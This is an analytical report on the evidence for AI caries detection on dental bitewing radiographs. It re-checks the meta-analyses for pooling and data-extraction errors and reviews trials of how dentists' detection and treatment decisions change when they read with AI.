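Reviewers can reasonably average the bitewing studies, but the average poorly predicts how any particular program will perform. The reviews also contain errors. In the most consequential error, Ammar and Kühnisch counted 90 filled teeth without decay as decayed, and correcting this lowers their pooled sensitivity from 87 to about 83 per cent. Another review has pooled results that are impossible as printed. Most of the other errors don't change the conclusions.

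### How the averaging works

Ammar and Kühnisch used a bivariate random-effects model, which averages sensitivity and specificity together. It works in four steps:

1. For each study, the model takes the number of decayed cases that the program flagged and the number of sound cases that it left alone. It treats both as chance results around the study's true sensitivity and specificity, so a study with few cases carries less information.
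2. It converts both percentages to log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). A sensitivity of 87 per cent becomes 1.90. Log odds have no upper or lower limit, so a bell curve can describe them.
3. It assumes that the true values differ between studies and follow a two-dimensional bell curve. This curve has two averages, two spreads and one correlation.
4. It finds the five numbers that best fit the counts and converts the two averages back to percentages.

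The correlation accounts for the trade-off between sensitivity and specificity. Among the five pooled studies, the three with the highest sensitivity have the three lowest specificities. But five studies provide only ten percentages for estimating five numbers, so the spreads and the correlation are very uncertain.

The random-effects assumption also determines how much weight each study gets. In a simplified calculation for sensitivity alone, based on the printed counts, every study gets between 18 and 21 per cent, although Chen and colleagues had 536 decayed cases and Panyarak and colleagues only 126. If the model treated all the differences between studies as chance, Chen's study would get 45 per cent of the weight and the average sensitivity would be 79 per cent instead of 87.

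### The average and the next study

Ammar and Kühnisch draw two regions around the average on their plot of sensitivity against specificity. The 95 per cent confidence region shows where the average itself probably lies. The prediction region shows where a future study similar to the existing ones would probably fall. Adding studies shrinks the confidence region, but the prediction region always stays at least as wide as the real differences between studies.

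For a single measure, the two intervals are:

confidence interval = μ ± 1.96 × SE

prediction interval = μ ± 1.96 × √(τ² + SE²)

In the simplified calculation, the average log odds (μ) is 1.89, its standard error (SE) is 0.36 and the spread of the true values between studies (τ) is 0.78. These values give a confidence interval for sensitivity of 76 to 93 per cent, almost the same as the published 76 to 94, and a prediction interval of 55 to 97 per cent. The prediction interval is too narrow because the formula treats τ as exactly known. Allowing for the uncertainty in estimating τ from only five studies widens the interval to about 30 to 99 per cent.

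The five studies behind the figure "87 per cent (76 to 94)" are compatible with the next detector finding only half of the decay, though a dentist who reads that figure may expect it to find at least three-quarters.

### Should reviewers pool these studies at all?

Pooling helps because a single test on a few hundred radiographs is often imprecise, and without an average, readers tend to remember the best result. Ammar and Kühnisch included only bitewings because they blame the mix of image types for earlier reviewers' difficulty with meta-analysis. They also printed the counts for every pooled study, so others can check their work.

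Restricting the images to bitewings still left the studies with different tasks, however. In *A unified convolution neural network for dental caries classification* (Suttapak, Panyarak and colleagues, 2022), one radiologist cut single teeth out of bitewings and sorted them into classes, including teeth with decay under a filling. Chen and colleagues had three experts mark lesions on whole bitewings, counted surfaces and left out those with fillings. Averaging the two sensitivities therefore does not give a sensitivity for either task.

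The differences are wider in Arzani and colleagues' pool, where chance explains less than 5 per cent of the variation between studies. I², the share that chance does not explain, does not measure how large the differences are, because it rises with the size of the studies. If two detectors find 84 and 86 per cent of decay in separate tests with 10,000 independent decayed surfaces each, I² is about 94 per cent, although the difference hardly matters to a dentist. *A meta-epidemiological study of reporting of heterogeneity measures in Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (2020) examined how Cochrane reviews quantify such differences and proposed alternative measures.

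Sensitivity, specificity and the odds ratio all differed significantly between types of image (p < 0.001 for each), which is the stronger objection to Arzani's average. One of the outliers was a study of decay related to radiotherapy, a different problem from routine caries screening.

Bennett, Tiplady and Taylor (2025), in *Can AI find the cavities in caries prediction and diagnosis?*, raised similar doubts about a 2024 review of decay in young children by Rokhshad and colleagues. That review included 21 studies, seven on detection and 14 on prediction, and pooled six of them to get a sensitivity of 80 per cent and a specificity of 81 per cent. Bennett and colleagues wrote that the wide differences between studies probably limit how far the results apply elsewhere and that pooling did not help the analysis. They also thought the pooled figures did not support the review's suggestion that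 AI could improve on clinicians working alone, though they still saw a role for AI as an additional check.

The clustering of teeth within mouths, which Chaple Gil and colleagues also give as a reason not to pool, hardly affects the average of Ammar and Kühnisch's five studies, because most of the uncertainty in that average comes from differences between studies. Tripling every study's sampling variance, which corresponds to a design effect of 3, changes the simplified result only from 87 per cent (76 to 93) to 86 per cent (75 to 93).

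On balance, pooling the bitewing studies is defensible if reviewers present the result as a description of past tests. The 87 per cent figure is roughly how often networks from the early 2020s agreed with expert labels in their developers' tests. It is a useful check on marketing, since a vendor who advertises 99 per cent should have to explain how its test differed. Dentists can't use it to predict what share of real decay a particular product will find in the clinic.

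### Filled teeth that count as decayed

The 87 per cent is probably too high. The highest figure included in it is a sensitivity of 96 per cent, for a network built by Suttapak and colleagues. They tested the network on 450 pictures of single teeth, 90 from each of five classes, and published a table of its answers. The next table regroups those answers.

| True condition (90 teeth each) | Network chose any kind of decay | Network chose any label except "sound" |
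|---|---|---|
| Sound | 14 | 16 |
| Filled, no decay | 9 | 89 |
| Enamel decay | 81 | 82 |
| Dentine decay | 85 | 86 |
| Decay under a filling | 69 | 90 |

Ammar and Kühnisch list 347 true positives for this study, which is the sum of the last four numbers in the right-hand column. They appear to have compared sound teeth with all the others, so a filled tooth without decay counted as diseased. The 347 include 89 filled teeth without decay and 23 decayed teeth that the network had labelled as filled and free of decay.

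If only decay counts as disease, the network found 235 of 270 decayed teeth and correctly identified 157 of the 180 others as free of decay, so its sensitivity and specificity were both 87 per cent. Suttapak and colleagues reported similar results when they trained networks to give a yes or no answer. Their most accurate network had a sensitivity of 85 per cent and an accuracy of 87 per cent.

Replacing the counts in the simplified calculation gives:

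| Average of the five studies | Printed counts | Corrected counts |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 87% (76–93) | 83% (75–90) |
| Prediction interval for sensitivity | 55–97% | 59–95% |
| Specificity | 89% (76–96) | 90% (78–96) |

The correction is consistent with Ammar and Kühnisch's view that the programs are promising, and 83 per cent lies well inside their published interval. But it weakens the apparent link between high sensitivity and a high share of decayed cases, because 60 per cent of the teeth in Suttapak's test were decayed, not 80 per cent, and its sensitivity was lower than in two of the other studies.

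The same answers show that the analysis by lesion depth mixes two kinds of error: overlooking a lesion and misclassifying its depth or type. The reviewers counted 21 of Suttapak's 90 enamel lesions as missed, but the network had labelled 12 of those 21 as another kind of decay. It labelled 90 per cent of enamel lesions and 94 per cent of dentine lesions as some kind of decay, compared with 77 and 79 per cent in the review. A wrong depth could still lead to the wrong treatment.

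### False alarms that count as missed lesions

The reviewers seem to have entered false alarms as missed lesions when they recorded Chen and colleagues' results by lesion depth. The table compares the counts in Chen's paper with those in the review. In the last row, the figure for Chen's paper is the number of sound surfaces minus the false alarms at that depth.

| | Dentine, Chen's paper | Dentine, review | Enamel, Chen's paper | Enamel, review |
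|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 225 | 225 | 163 | 163 |
| False negatives | 60 | 44 | 88 | 72 |
| False positives | 44 | 163 | 72 | 225 |
| True negatives | 1,507 | 72 | 1,479 | 44 |

The reviewers seem to have treated 225, 44, 163 and 72 as a complete 2 × 2 table, using the two numbers for the other depth as false positives and true negatives. This reading accounts for all eight of the review's counts, but only the reviewers can confirm it.

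The error means that the printed "sensitivities" of 84 per cent for dentine and 69 per cent for enamel are positive predictive values. The printed "specificity" of 31 per cent for dentine is the share of enamel flags that were false, and the 16 per cent for enamel is the share of dentine flags that were false. The network's actual specificity, measured on sound surfaces, was about 97 per cent for dentine and 95 per cent for enamel.

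Ammar and Kühnisch noted that these specificities were far from those of the other studies. Their main explanation was that Chen's team had labelled only decayed tissue during training, which left the network without a clear model of sound tissue. They also suggested a low cut-off, differences in how common each kind of lesion was, and a less capable type of network. They concluded that it is critical for developers to label healthy tissue too.

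That recommendation may still be good advice, but the corrected counts provide no evidence for it. The gap in sensitivity between dentine and enamel, however, stays at 13 points after the correction. Simply adding up the review's counts for the three studies reproduces its pooled sensitivities of 84 per cent for dentine and 71 per cent for enamel. With Chen's correct counts, the same sum gives 81 and 68 per cent.

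Chen and colleagues' paper also contains a slip. It twice gives the share of sound surfaces that the network misdiagnosed as 0.7 per cent, but the counts it reports, 116 of 1,551, work out to 7.5 per cent.

### Several odds ratios for one analysis

The numbers in Arzani and colleagues' review also disagree, though with less effect. Their pooled results imply four different diagnostic odds ratios:

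| Source of the odds ratio | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled log odds ratio | e^4.37 | 79 |
| Figure in the text | Printed directly | 70.9 |
| Pooled likelihood ratios | 10.443 / 0.168 | 62 |
| Pooled sensitivity and specificity | (0.85 / 0.15) × (0.90 / 0.10) | 51 |

Some disagreement is normal, because averaging odds ratios across studies gives a different result from averaging sensitivities and specificities and then calculating an odds ratio. But the reviewers present 70.9 as the log odds ratio of 4.37 converted back to an odds ratio, and the two figures don't match. The 70.9 is at the centre of its own interval on the log scale, so it may come from a second analysis with different software.

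The intervals also differ within the paper. For sensitivity, the abstract gives 83 to 93 per cent around an average of 85, while a later table gives 81 to 89. The reviewers say they used the Wald method, which produces symmetrical intervals on the scale of the calculation. Only the table's interval fits that method, so it is the safer one to quote. Elsewhere, the reviewers describe a positive likelihood ratio of 10.443 as "8.47" times more likely.

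None of this changes their comparison with visual examination and fluorescence devices, because even the lowest of the four odds ratios, 51, is well above the figures they quote for both. But the comparison would be unfair even with the arithmetic corrected, because the reference standards differed.

### Pooled results that cannot be right

Luke and Rezallah's *Accuracy of artificial intelligence in caries detection* (2025) has more serious errors. It reviews 21 studies, pools up to 14 of them, and reports an odds ratio of about 2.72 for overall accuracy, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of "14.65 to 14.65". The interval has identical ends, which is impossible when the studies vary, and it does not contain the estimate, as it should.

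An odds ratio compares two groups, but a single sensitivity describes only one. The reviewers probably divided the percentage of lesions found in each study by the percentage missed. They report sensitivities for individual studies from 71 to 98.85 per cent and "odds ratios" from 2.448 to 85.957. Dividing 71 by 29 gives 2.448, and dividing 98.85 by 1.15 gives 85.957. These figures are the odds that a program finds a lesion, and they do not compare AI with dentists or any other method.

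Luke and Rezallah report a pooled value for sensitivity of 1.258, which is lower than the value for any of the individual studies. A weighted average can't fall outside the range of the numbers that go into it. If 1.258 were read as odds, it would mean a sensitivity of 56 per cent. They interpret it as no significant association between "the examined factor" and the outcome, yet conclude that AI has high sensitivity.

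They also report specificities ranging from "0.82%" to 98.19 per cent. The lower figure is probably meant to be 0.82, or 82 per cent. The error is harmless if it appears only in the text, but if 0.82 per cent was used in the calculation, it distorted the average of 87.9 per cent.

The choice of studies raises further doubts. Luke and Rezallah set out to review X-ray images, but the highest sensitivity they cite, 98.85 per cent, comes from a study of optical coherence tomography, which makes images with light. Another study they cite is about predicting decay next to impacted wisdom teeth rather than detecting existing decay.

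Because of these faults, the pooled results provide no usable estimate of sensitivity and no evidence for the reviewers' claim that AI frequently outperforms conventional methods. Readers can still use the review to find individual studies, but they should take the results from the original papers. The review's errors are not evidence that the programs in those studies perform badly.

### Studies that nobody looked at

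Chaple Gil and colleagues did not average the studies' results, so their review has no averaging errors, but it has the weakest record of how it selected studies. Before screening, automatic rules removed 130,245 records based on record types, keywords and other database fields. The team kept neither the full set of removed records nor the number that each rule removed, so nobody can check the rules now.

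If the rules wrongly removed even one record in 10,000, they would have discarded 13 relevant records, nearly half the number of studies in the final review. The review includes only nine studies of bitewings alone, from a search up to June 2026, whereas Ammar and Kühnisch had found 14 by November 2023 and Carvalho and colleagues had found 21 by August 2024. Different inclusion criteria could explain part of this shortfall, but it is large enough to suspect that the rules removed eligible studies.

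Doubt about whether the search was complete weakens every statement about how common something is in the literature, such as the finding that only five of 28 studies tested a program on outside data. It also affects the "very low" certainty rating, because Chaple Gil and colleagues say gaps in their own records contributed to it. Their main argument against a single benchmark, that the studies' tasks differ too much, does not depend on a complete search.

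### What the quality ratings missed

AMSTAR 2 is a checklist of 16 questions for judging systematic reviews. Arzani and colleagues applied it to the reviews they found and excluded five as "critically low" in quality. They rated four of the other 14 high, eight moderate and two low. Mohammad-Rahimi and colleagues' review was rated high, Ammar and Kühnisch's moderate, and Albano and colleagues' low. The last received negative answers on whether it had a protocol and whether it explained differences between studies.

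Arzani and colleagues' overall ratings are not consistent with their answers to the 16 questions used to assess each review. They gave the same 16 answers for a 2022 caries review by Khanagar and colleagues, a 2021 review by the same group and the 2020 review by Prados-Privado and colleagues, but rated the first high and the other two moderate.

None of the 14 reviews reported who funded the studies it included, so readers can't use them to compare company-funded research with the rest. Only two contained a meta-analysis, and neither examined how the studies' risk of bias affected the pooled result.

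AMSTAR 2 also has limits here, since its developers designed it for reviews of treatments, not of diagnostic tests. It also covers only whether two people extracted the data, not whether the data are right. Ammar and Kühnisch's review got a "yes" on that item because both reviewers extracted the counts, yet its figures for Suttapak's and Chen's studies contain errors. Finding them requires comparing the review with the original papers.

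### How much the reviews overlap

Arzani and colleagues also measured how many studies the 14 reviews share, using the corrected covered area:

corrected covered area = (N − r) / (r × c − r)

Here r is the number of different studies, c is the number of reviews and N is the total number of study appearances across all the reviews. The result is 0 if no study appears twice and 100 per cent if every review includes every study. Arzani and colleagues found 6.9 per cent, which they call moderate. With 137 studies and 14 reviews, this implies about 260 appearances, so the average study appears in nearly two reviews.

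That average understates the overlap between reviews of the same question because it includes pairs that could hardly share a study, such as Ammar and Kühnisch's review of bitewings and a 2023 review by Moharrami and colleagues that covered only photographs. Reviews of radiographs share more of their studies, so a flaw in one study can affect several reviews' averages.

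## Does AI read better than dentists, and does it improve their treatment decisions?

AI programs have outscored dentists on some sets of radiographs and scored below them on others. Dentists who use a program tend to shift towards its readings, so they may find more decay with a program that flags it readily and less with one that flags it sparingly. The published experiments do not show that AI improves treatment decisions. In a Berlin trial that recorded treatment plans, dentists found more early decay with AI but also chose invasive treatment more often.

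### AI and dentists on the same radiographs

In an early comparison, AI detected much more decay than dentists did. *Detecting caries lesions of different radiographic extension on bitewings using deep learning* (Cantu, Gehrung and colleagues, 2020) trained a network on 3,293 bitewings and compared it with seven dentists on another 141. The network had a sensitivity of 75 per cent, while the dentists averaged 36 per cent. Its specificity was 83 per cent against the dentists' 91 per cent, but this difference was not statistically significant. The network found at least 70 per cent of the early lesions, while six of the seven dentists found fewer than a quarter.

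Four other dentists had set the reference standard by marking the decay on every image. An area counted as decayed if any of the four had marked it. This rule picks up lesions that most dentists overlook, but it also keeps every false alarm. Suppose four dentists label 1,000 surfaces, of which 100 are decayed. Together they find all the decay, but each also wrongly marks 3 per cent of the 900 sound surfaces, independently of the others. The reference standard would then contain about 103 false lesions as well as the 100 real ones, so a dentist who made no mistakes would match only 100 of the 203 and score a sensitivity of 49 per cent.

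Real labellers make some of the same errors, so the effect on the Berlin figures was probably smaller. But unlike the seven dentists, the network had learned from labels made by the same generous rule. The network's balanced accuracy was also higher, at 79 per cent against about 64 per cent for the dentists, so a lower cut-off for calling decay does not explain the whole gap.

In a newer comparison, by contrast, the AI found less of the decay than dentists did. *Human-AI Collaboration in Proximal Early Caries Lesion Detection* (Gonzalez-Valenzuela, Vu and colleagues, 2026) used 25 bitewings from a dental school in Amsterdam, on which three radiologists had jointly graded 369 approximal surfaces. The commercial program dentalXrai Pro found 55 per cent of the decayed surfaces, with a specificity of 99 per cent. Reading without it, six general dentists found an average of 72 per cent, with a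 specificity of 92 per cent, and six dental radiologists found an average of 78 per cent, with a specificity of 91 per cent. All the readers had ties to the same school as the panel, which may have raised their scores.

*From remote screening to precision prevention* describes a randomized trial on 200 radiographs that found a much smaller difference. The AI had a sensitivity of 88 per cent and a specificity of 91 per cent, compared with 84 and 88 per cent for human readers. If each radiograph counted once, these differences could easily be due to chance.

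### With and without prompts in Manchester

Dentists in a clinic read radiographs together with the program, so trials of dentists using AI are more informative than trials that compare dentists with AI. In *The ADEPT study*, Devlin, Williams and colleagues (2021) randomly divided 23 dentists into two groups that read the same 24 bitewings. For one group, a program called AssistDent marked possible enamel lesions between the teeth with orange arrows, and the dentists could delete, move or add arrows. The radiographs came from a teaching hospital and several general practices, and the developers had not used them to train the program.

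Six specialists had labelled the images, with at least three reading each one. As in Cantu and colleagues' study, a lesion counted if even one specialist marked it. This gave 65 enamel lesions and 241 sound surfaces.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Dentists | 11 | 12 |
| Sensitivity for enamel lesions | 44.3% | 75.8% |
| Specificity | 96.3% | 85.4% |
| Lesions found per dentist, of 65 | 29 | 49 |
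| False alarms per dentist, on 241 sound surfaces | 9 | 35 |

Devlin and colleagues describe this as a 71 per cent increase in sensitivity and an 11 per cent decrease in specificity. Both are relative changes, and the second makes the rise in false positives look small. The share of sound surfaces that dentists wrongly marked as decayed roughly quadrupled, from 3.7 to 14.6 per cent.

About 20% of the surfaces in this test had an enamel lesion. The next table applies the same sensitivity and specificity to 1,000 surfaces, 100 of which have an enamel lesion.

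| Per 1,000 surfaces | Without AI | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesions found | 44 | 76 | +32 |
| Lesions missed | 56 | 24 | −32 |
| Sound surfaces marked as decayed | 33 | 131 | +98 |
| Share of marks that are right | 57% | 37% | −20 points |

The AI adds about three false alarms for every extra lesion it detects. If only 50 of the 1,000 surfaces had enamel decay, it would add 16 correct detections and 104 false alarms, or more than six false alarms for each extra lesion detected.

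Some of these false alarms may be real lesions that none of the specialists saw. The reference standard probably also favored the group with prompts, because the program was trained on labels from the same panel and its arrows would tend to point at what those specialists mark. Three of the four researchers held posts at the company that makes AssistDent. The study's 23 dentists are enough to show that the prompts changed how people read these 24 images, but the effect could be larger or smaller on other images.

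Reviewers disagree about how far to trust the trial. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Dentistry*, a review of 19 studies, rates it the only one at low risk of bias in every domain, but Chaple Gil and colleagues rate it at high risk. *Artificial Intelligence Integrated with Intraoral Digital Imaging in Dental Caries Detection* answers "can't tell" on whether the benefits outweigh the harms.

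### When a false alarm does harm

Devlin and colleagues argue that false alarms carry little risk if dentists follow guidelines and do not fill teeth with enamel-only decay. Dentists usually manage such decay with advice on diet and cleaning between the teeth, with fluoride, or sometimes with resin infiltration, in which a liquid resin soaks into the porous enamel and hardens. A patient whose sound tooth was wrongly flagged would therefore get some unnecessary preventive care, which the researchers acknowledge uses up limited resources.

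The Amsterdam panel's treatment plans support this argument as it applies to experts. Of 96 enamel lesions, the three radiologists chose to monitor 91 per cent, do nothing about 7 per cent and fill 2 per cent. If dentists filled 2 per cent of everything they called enamel decay, the 98 extra false alarms in the table would lead to about two unnecessary fillings. If they filled 20 per cent, they would place about 20 unnecessary fillings, plus about six in early lesions that might have needed only prevention.

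Misjudging a lesion's depth can matter more than a false alarm. The same panel chose to fill 67 per cent of lesions in the outer dentine, so a dentist who mistakes an enamel lesion for an outer dentine lesion is far more likely to drill. Gonzalez-Valenzuela and colleagues recommend that programs report a lesion's stage as well as its position. The version they tested marked only the position.

### The Berlin trial and the choice to drill

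Mertens and colleagues recorded treatment decisions as well as detections. *Impact of artificial intelligence on dentists' gaze during caries detection* (Arsiwala-Scheppach, Castner and colleagues, 2023) describes their trial, which ran in Berlin from October 2020 to January 2021. Each of 22 dentists read 20 bitewings chosen at random from a pool of 140. Before each image, the dentist drew a slip from an envelope to decide whether to use the AI, dentalXrai Pro. The dentists always looked at the plain radiograph first. If they had drawn AI, they could then switch its coloured overlay on and off. For every image, they told an assistant which lesions they saw and how they would treat each one.

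This design compares each dentist with and without AI, so differences in skill between two groups cannot distort the result. Chaple Gil and colleagues report that average sensitivity rose from 72 to 81 per cent and the AUC from 0.85 to 0.89, with no significant change in specificity. According to DrBicuspid's *AI system improves dentists' ability to detect caries*, the gain in sensitivity came from enamel lesions, and dentists found dentine lesions about as well without AI.

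Dentists also chose more invasive treatment with AI, even though most of the additional lesions were of a kind that rarely needs drilling. They may have treated some faint new findings like obvious cavities, or an overlay may have made a lesion look more serious. The trial does not show which explanation is right. The researchers warned of overtreatment and, in Dental Tribune's *Study highlights how artificial intelligence can be used for detection of caries*, suggested giving dentists treatment recommendations for each lesion depth.

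Falk Schwendicke, one of the researchers, co-founded the company that makes the software. This is a reason to be cautious about the gain in sensitivity, but there is little reason to doubt the rise in invasive treatment, since that finding does not help sell the product. The reference standard was again expert opinion on radiographs, all from one hospital.

The team also tracked the dentists' eyes. With AI, dentists looked more often at teeth with fillings or other restorations (a median of 68 times per image, against 47) and less often at teeth with neither decay nor restorations (25 against 32). Their gaze moved less steadily from one tooth to its neighbour. Arsiwala-Scheppach and colleagues interpret the overall pattern as more efficient viewing, but only four of their 27 main comparisons between the groups were statistically significant, and dentists' eyes did not reach decayed teeth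 significantly faster with AI. Looking less at teeth the AI has not marked saves effort when the AI is right, but reduces the chance of noticing a lesion it has missed.

### What the extra detections cost over a lifetime

A filling is not a permanent repair, so an unnecessary one can start a series of larger treatments. *Cost-effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence for Proximal Caries Detection* (Schwendicke, Rossi and colleagues, 2020) uses a computer model in which a tooth each year either stays as it is or moves to another state, such as early decay, a filling, a crown or extraction. In the model, a filling has a 1.6 per cent chance each year of developing a problem that needs further treatment. At that rate, about half of all fillings would need further treatment within 40 years. A quarter of these problems lead to root-canal treatment and a tenth to extraction.

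The model simulated the back teeth of 12-year-olds over their lifetimes, using German prices. With AI, teeth lasted an average of 64 years and cost 298 euros each, compared with 62 years and 322 euros without it. AI was both cheaper and more effective in over 77 per cent of the simulations. These results assumed that dentists treated early lesions with resin infiltration. When the researchers assumed instead that dentists filled every lesion they found, AI was more expensive and less effective.

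Two other assumptions favoured AI. First, the model used a sensitivity of 68 per cent for AI on early lesions, which Cantu and colleagues had measured against dentists' labels. For unaided dentists it used 24 to 36 per cent, from a review that included studies with stronger reference standards. AI kept its advantage when the researchers used the scores of Cantu's seven dentists instead. Second, the model used the network's own accuracy for the AI group, which assumes dentists would accept everything the network marked.

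Schwendicke, Mertens and colleagues (2022), in *Cost-effectiveness of AI for caries detection*, replaced these assumptions with what dentists found and planned in the Berlin trial, and the advantage disappeared. Starting from age 31, patients' teeth lasted an average of 49 years at a cost of 330 euros, with or without AI. AI was the more cost-effective choice in 41 per cent of simulations, and reading without AI in 43 per cent. The researchers attribute the lost advantage to the additional invasive treatment, which added costs and cancelled out the benefit of finding decay earlier.

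These studies simulated teeth and treatment fees in Germany and did not follow any patients. Together, they suggest that better detection is worthwhile only if dentists treat early lesions conservatively.

### Dentists who follow the program

The dentists in Manchester and Berlin detected a larger share of the decay when they used AI, but the general dentists and radiologists in Amsterdam detected a smaller share. Gonzalez-Valenzuela and colleagues had 18 people read 25 bitewings unaided, then read them again with dentalXrai Pro at least four weeks later.

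| Readers | Sensitivity without AI | Sensitivity with AI | Specificity without AI | Specificity with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six final-year students | 59% | 60% | 95% | 97% |
| Six general dentists | 72% | 64% | 92% | 97% |
| Six dental radiologists | 78% | 70% | 91% | 94% |
| Program alone | 55% | – | 99% | – |

On this test set, a general dentist using the program found about 12 fewer of the 152 lesions and raised about 11 fewer false alarms on the 217 sound surfaces. The dentists' average sensitivity moved about halfway towards the program's. Gonzalez-Valenzuela and colleagues suggest that the readers anchored on the program's marks and looked less carefully at unmarked surfaces.

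The study's main analysis measured how close each reader came to the panel's grade for a surface. Students improved slightly with AI, while the changes for dentists and radiologists were not statistically significant. With six readers in each group, the study could easily have missed a real effect on the dentists. The session with AI always came second, so practice or a change in the readers' habits may explain part of the difference in grading and part of the time saved, which averaged 12 minutes per session.

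The readers also reported more confidence with AI, even when they were wrong. Among students and general dentists, the gap in confidence between right and wrong answers narrowed, which makes confidence a less reliable sign of which readings should be rechecked.

The trials in Berlin and Amsterdam used versions 1.0.4 and 3.0.12.3 of the same brand of software. Dentists' sensitivity rose in Berlin and fell in Amsterdam. The versions, radiographs and trial designs all differed, so it is impossible to tell which difference mattered most. But a clinic cannot assume that a product will make its dentists more sensitive because an earlier version did so elsewhere. The tendency of dentists' readings to move towards the program's may explain why Manchester and Amsterdam had opposite results. AssistDent's prompts led dentists in Manchester to mark more surfaces, while the Amsterdam program marked few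 and its users became more cautious.

Direct evidence on wrong AI advice comes from a related dental task, finding bone loss between the roots of molars. *AI recommendations can degrade dental diagnostic accuracy* (Yesil, 2026) reports a randomized trial in which 60 dental faculty members and 62 students did this task. Accuracy was 87.8 per cent without AI, 84.0 per cent with marks on the image and 84.4 per cent with written advice. These differences were not statistically significant, so the title overstates the overall result. On some difficult cases, however, students who saw the marks agreed with wrong AI advice significantly more often. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment in which radiologists reading mammograms also followed wrong suggestions.

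### Students who train with AI

Dentists who learn with AI might become dependent on it, or might learn to see lesions they would otherwise miss. Alkattan, Alreshaid and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted training for proximal caries diagnosis by undergraduate dental students*, tested this with 79 students at two Saudi dental schools. After a first test, the students had one hour of teaching with the same 20 radiographs, with or without the AI program Second Opinion. The next day they graded 60 new tooth surfaces without AI.

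| | AI training, before | AI training, after | Ordinary training, before | Ordinary training, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct grades, of 60 | 30.0 | 27.7 | 28.8 | 27.4 |
| Minutes taken | 17.2 | 12.8 | 19.8 | 15.8 |

Neither group's score improved, and both groups sped up by almost the same amount (4.4 and 4.0 minutes). Alkattan and colleagues conclude that AI training made students more efficient, partly because the AI group finished the second test faster than the other group, but it had already been 2.6 minutes faster in the first test. They also point out that the average grading error grew significantly only in the group without AI, but the increases (0.12 and 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 5) were too similar to show a benefit. The study gives little reason to think that an hour with AI either helps or harms students' own reading.

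Training had more positive results in *Student Performance in Bitewing Caries Detection*. Students improved with every method, and an AI application worked about as well as established e-learning. Results varied more among students who trained with AI, perhaps because they used it in different ways.

### Does AI reduce missed decay and disagreement?

Dentists miss much early decay on radiographs, and even experts disagree widely about the same images, as Tichý, Kunt and colleagues (2024) found in *Automatic caries detection in bitewing radiographs—Part II*. An AI program that gives every dentist the same second opinion could plausibly help with both problems.

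The evidence that AI helps dentists miss less decay is fairly encouraging, at least when the program is sensitive. Besides the Manchester and Berlin trials, there is a study by Lee and colleagues in which three dentists read 50 bitewings, then revised their marks a few weeks later after seeing a network's output. Their sensitivities rose from 85, 86 and 69 per cent to 92, 94 and 79 per cent. The published percentages imply 47 additional correct detections across the three dentists, along with 37 false alarms.

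That study had no comparison group that reread the radiographs without AI, so some of the gain may come from the second look. Its false alarms are also hard to interpret because the reference standard was the three dentists' own consensus, which included every lesion any of them had marked before seeing the AI. Their first readings therefore had no false alarms, and a new mark prompted by the AI could count as a false alarm even if decay was present.

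*Assessment of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Software* reports an even larger benefit. With AI, the sensitivity of interns and specialists rose from 82 to 99 per cent, and their specificity rose from 82 to 97 per cent. The program alone scored 91 and 87 per cent. To beat the program on both measures, the readers must have corrected most of its errors while accepting its help with their own. This is possible, but it is very different from the drift towards the program in Amsterdam, and the result needs repeating elsewhere.

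Evidence that AI makes dentists more consistent is mixed. *Artificial Intelligence in Dental Treatment Planning and Diagnostic Decision-Making*, a review of 27 studies on many dental tasks, reports better agreement between readers and shorter reading times. In Amsterdam, the interval for students' agreement with the panel narrowed with AI from 0.49–0.70 to 0.62–0.71 on the kappa scale. General dentists also became more alike, but radiologists did not. In the Manchester trial, sensitivity varied about as much among dentists with AI as among those without it (standard deviations of 9.9 and 10.1 percentage points). Specificity varied about twice as much with AI (5.7 points versus 2.9), probably because some dentists rejected many of the false prompts and others accepted them.

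Greater agreement among dentists is also not always an improvement, because they may all be accepting the same AI error. Patients would benefit if AI brought careless readers closer to careful ones, but not if it led careful readers to overlook lesions that the program left unmarked.

The evidence of overtreatment is more limited than that of extra detections. It comes mainly from the treatment plans in the Berlin trial and simulations based on them. Dental Tribune reports that the review of 27 studies could draw no conclusions about AI's effect on treatment decisions or treatment success. Chaple Gil and colleagues, who searched up to June 2026, found no controlled study that measured patient outcomes in routine care. Some of the Berlin dentists took part at their own practices, but they read archived radiographs of patients who were not their own.

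### Clearance and the trials still needed

A product can get US clearance without evidence that dentists who use it choose better treatment or that their patients keep their teeth longer. In 2020 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued a rule for software that draws clinicians' attention to possible abnormalities on medical images, including caries on dental radiographs. It required makers to test the program alone and to show that it improves its users' reading of the images. A company can meet these conditions with a reader study on archived images, much like the one in Manchester. A cleared product may therefore help dentists detect decay and still lead to unnecessary fillings.

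A registered Dutch trial aims to measure treatment decisions directly. According to MedPath's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Dentists' Decision-Making Process During Caries Detection*, two groups of dentists will plan treatment from a set of bitewings, one with AI and the other without. A month later the groups will swap and read the same images again. Because one group starts with AI, the researchers can separate the effect of AI from that of practice, which the earlier study in Amsterdam could not do. The dentists will still work from radiographs alone. Giannakopoulos and colleagues call for trials that also measure overtreatment and take place in routine dental practice, where dentists would examine the patient and could check a doubtful finding at the next visit before deciding to drill.

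## Do other fields of medicine have the same problems, and what do they do to clinicians' trust?

Other fields of medicine have had the same problems. Several years ago, reviewers found too little outside testing of medical AI and too few fair comparisons. AI for breast screening now has much better evidence, from a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women that also counted the cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result. Experiments have found that clinicians can trust AI too much or too little. Even very experienced radiologists often followed wrong AI suggestions, while doctors in another trial gained almost nothing from a program that scored far higher than they did.

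### The record up to 2022

*A comparison of deep learning performance against health-care professionals in detecting diseases* (Liu et al., 2019) reviewed 82 studies that compared neural networks with clinicians on medical images. Only 25 tested the network on outside data, and only 14 of those tested clinicians on the same images. In these 14, the two groups performed almost equally. The networks had a pooled sensitivity of 87.0 per cent and specificity of 92.5 per cent, compared with 86.4 and 90.5 per cent for the clinicians. The reviewers used the most accurate result from each study, so these averages may be somewhat high.

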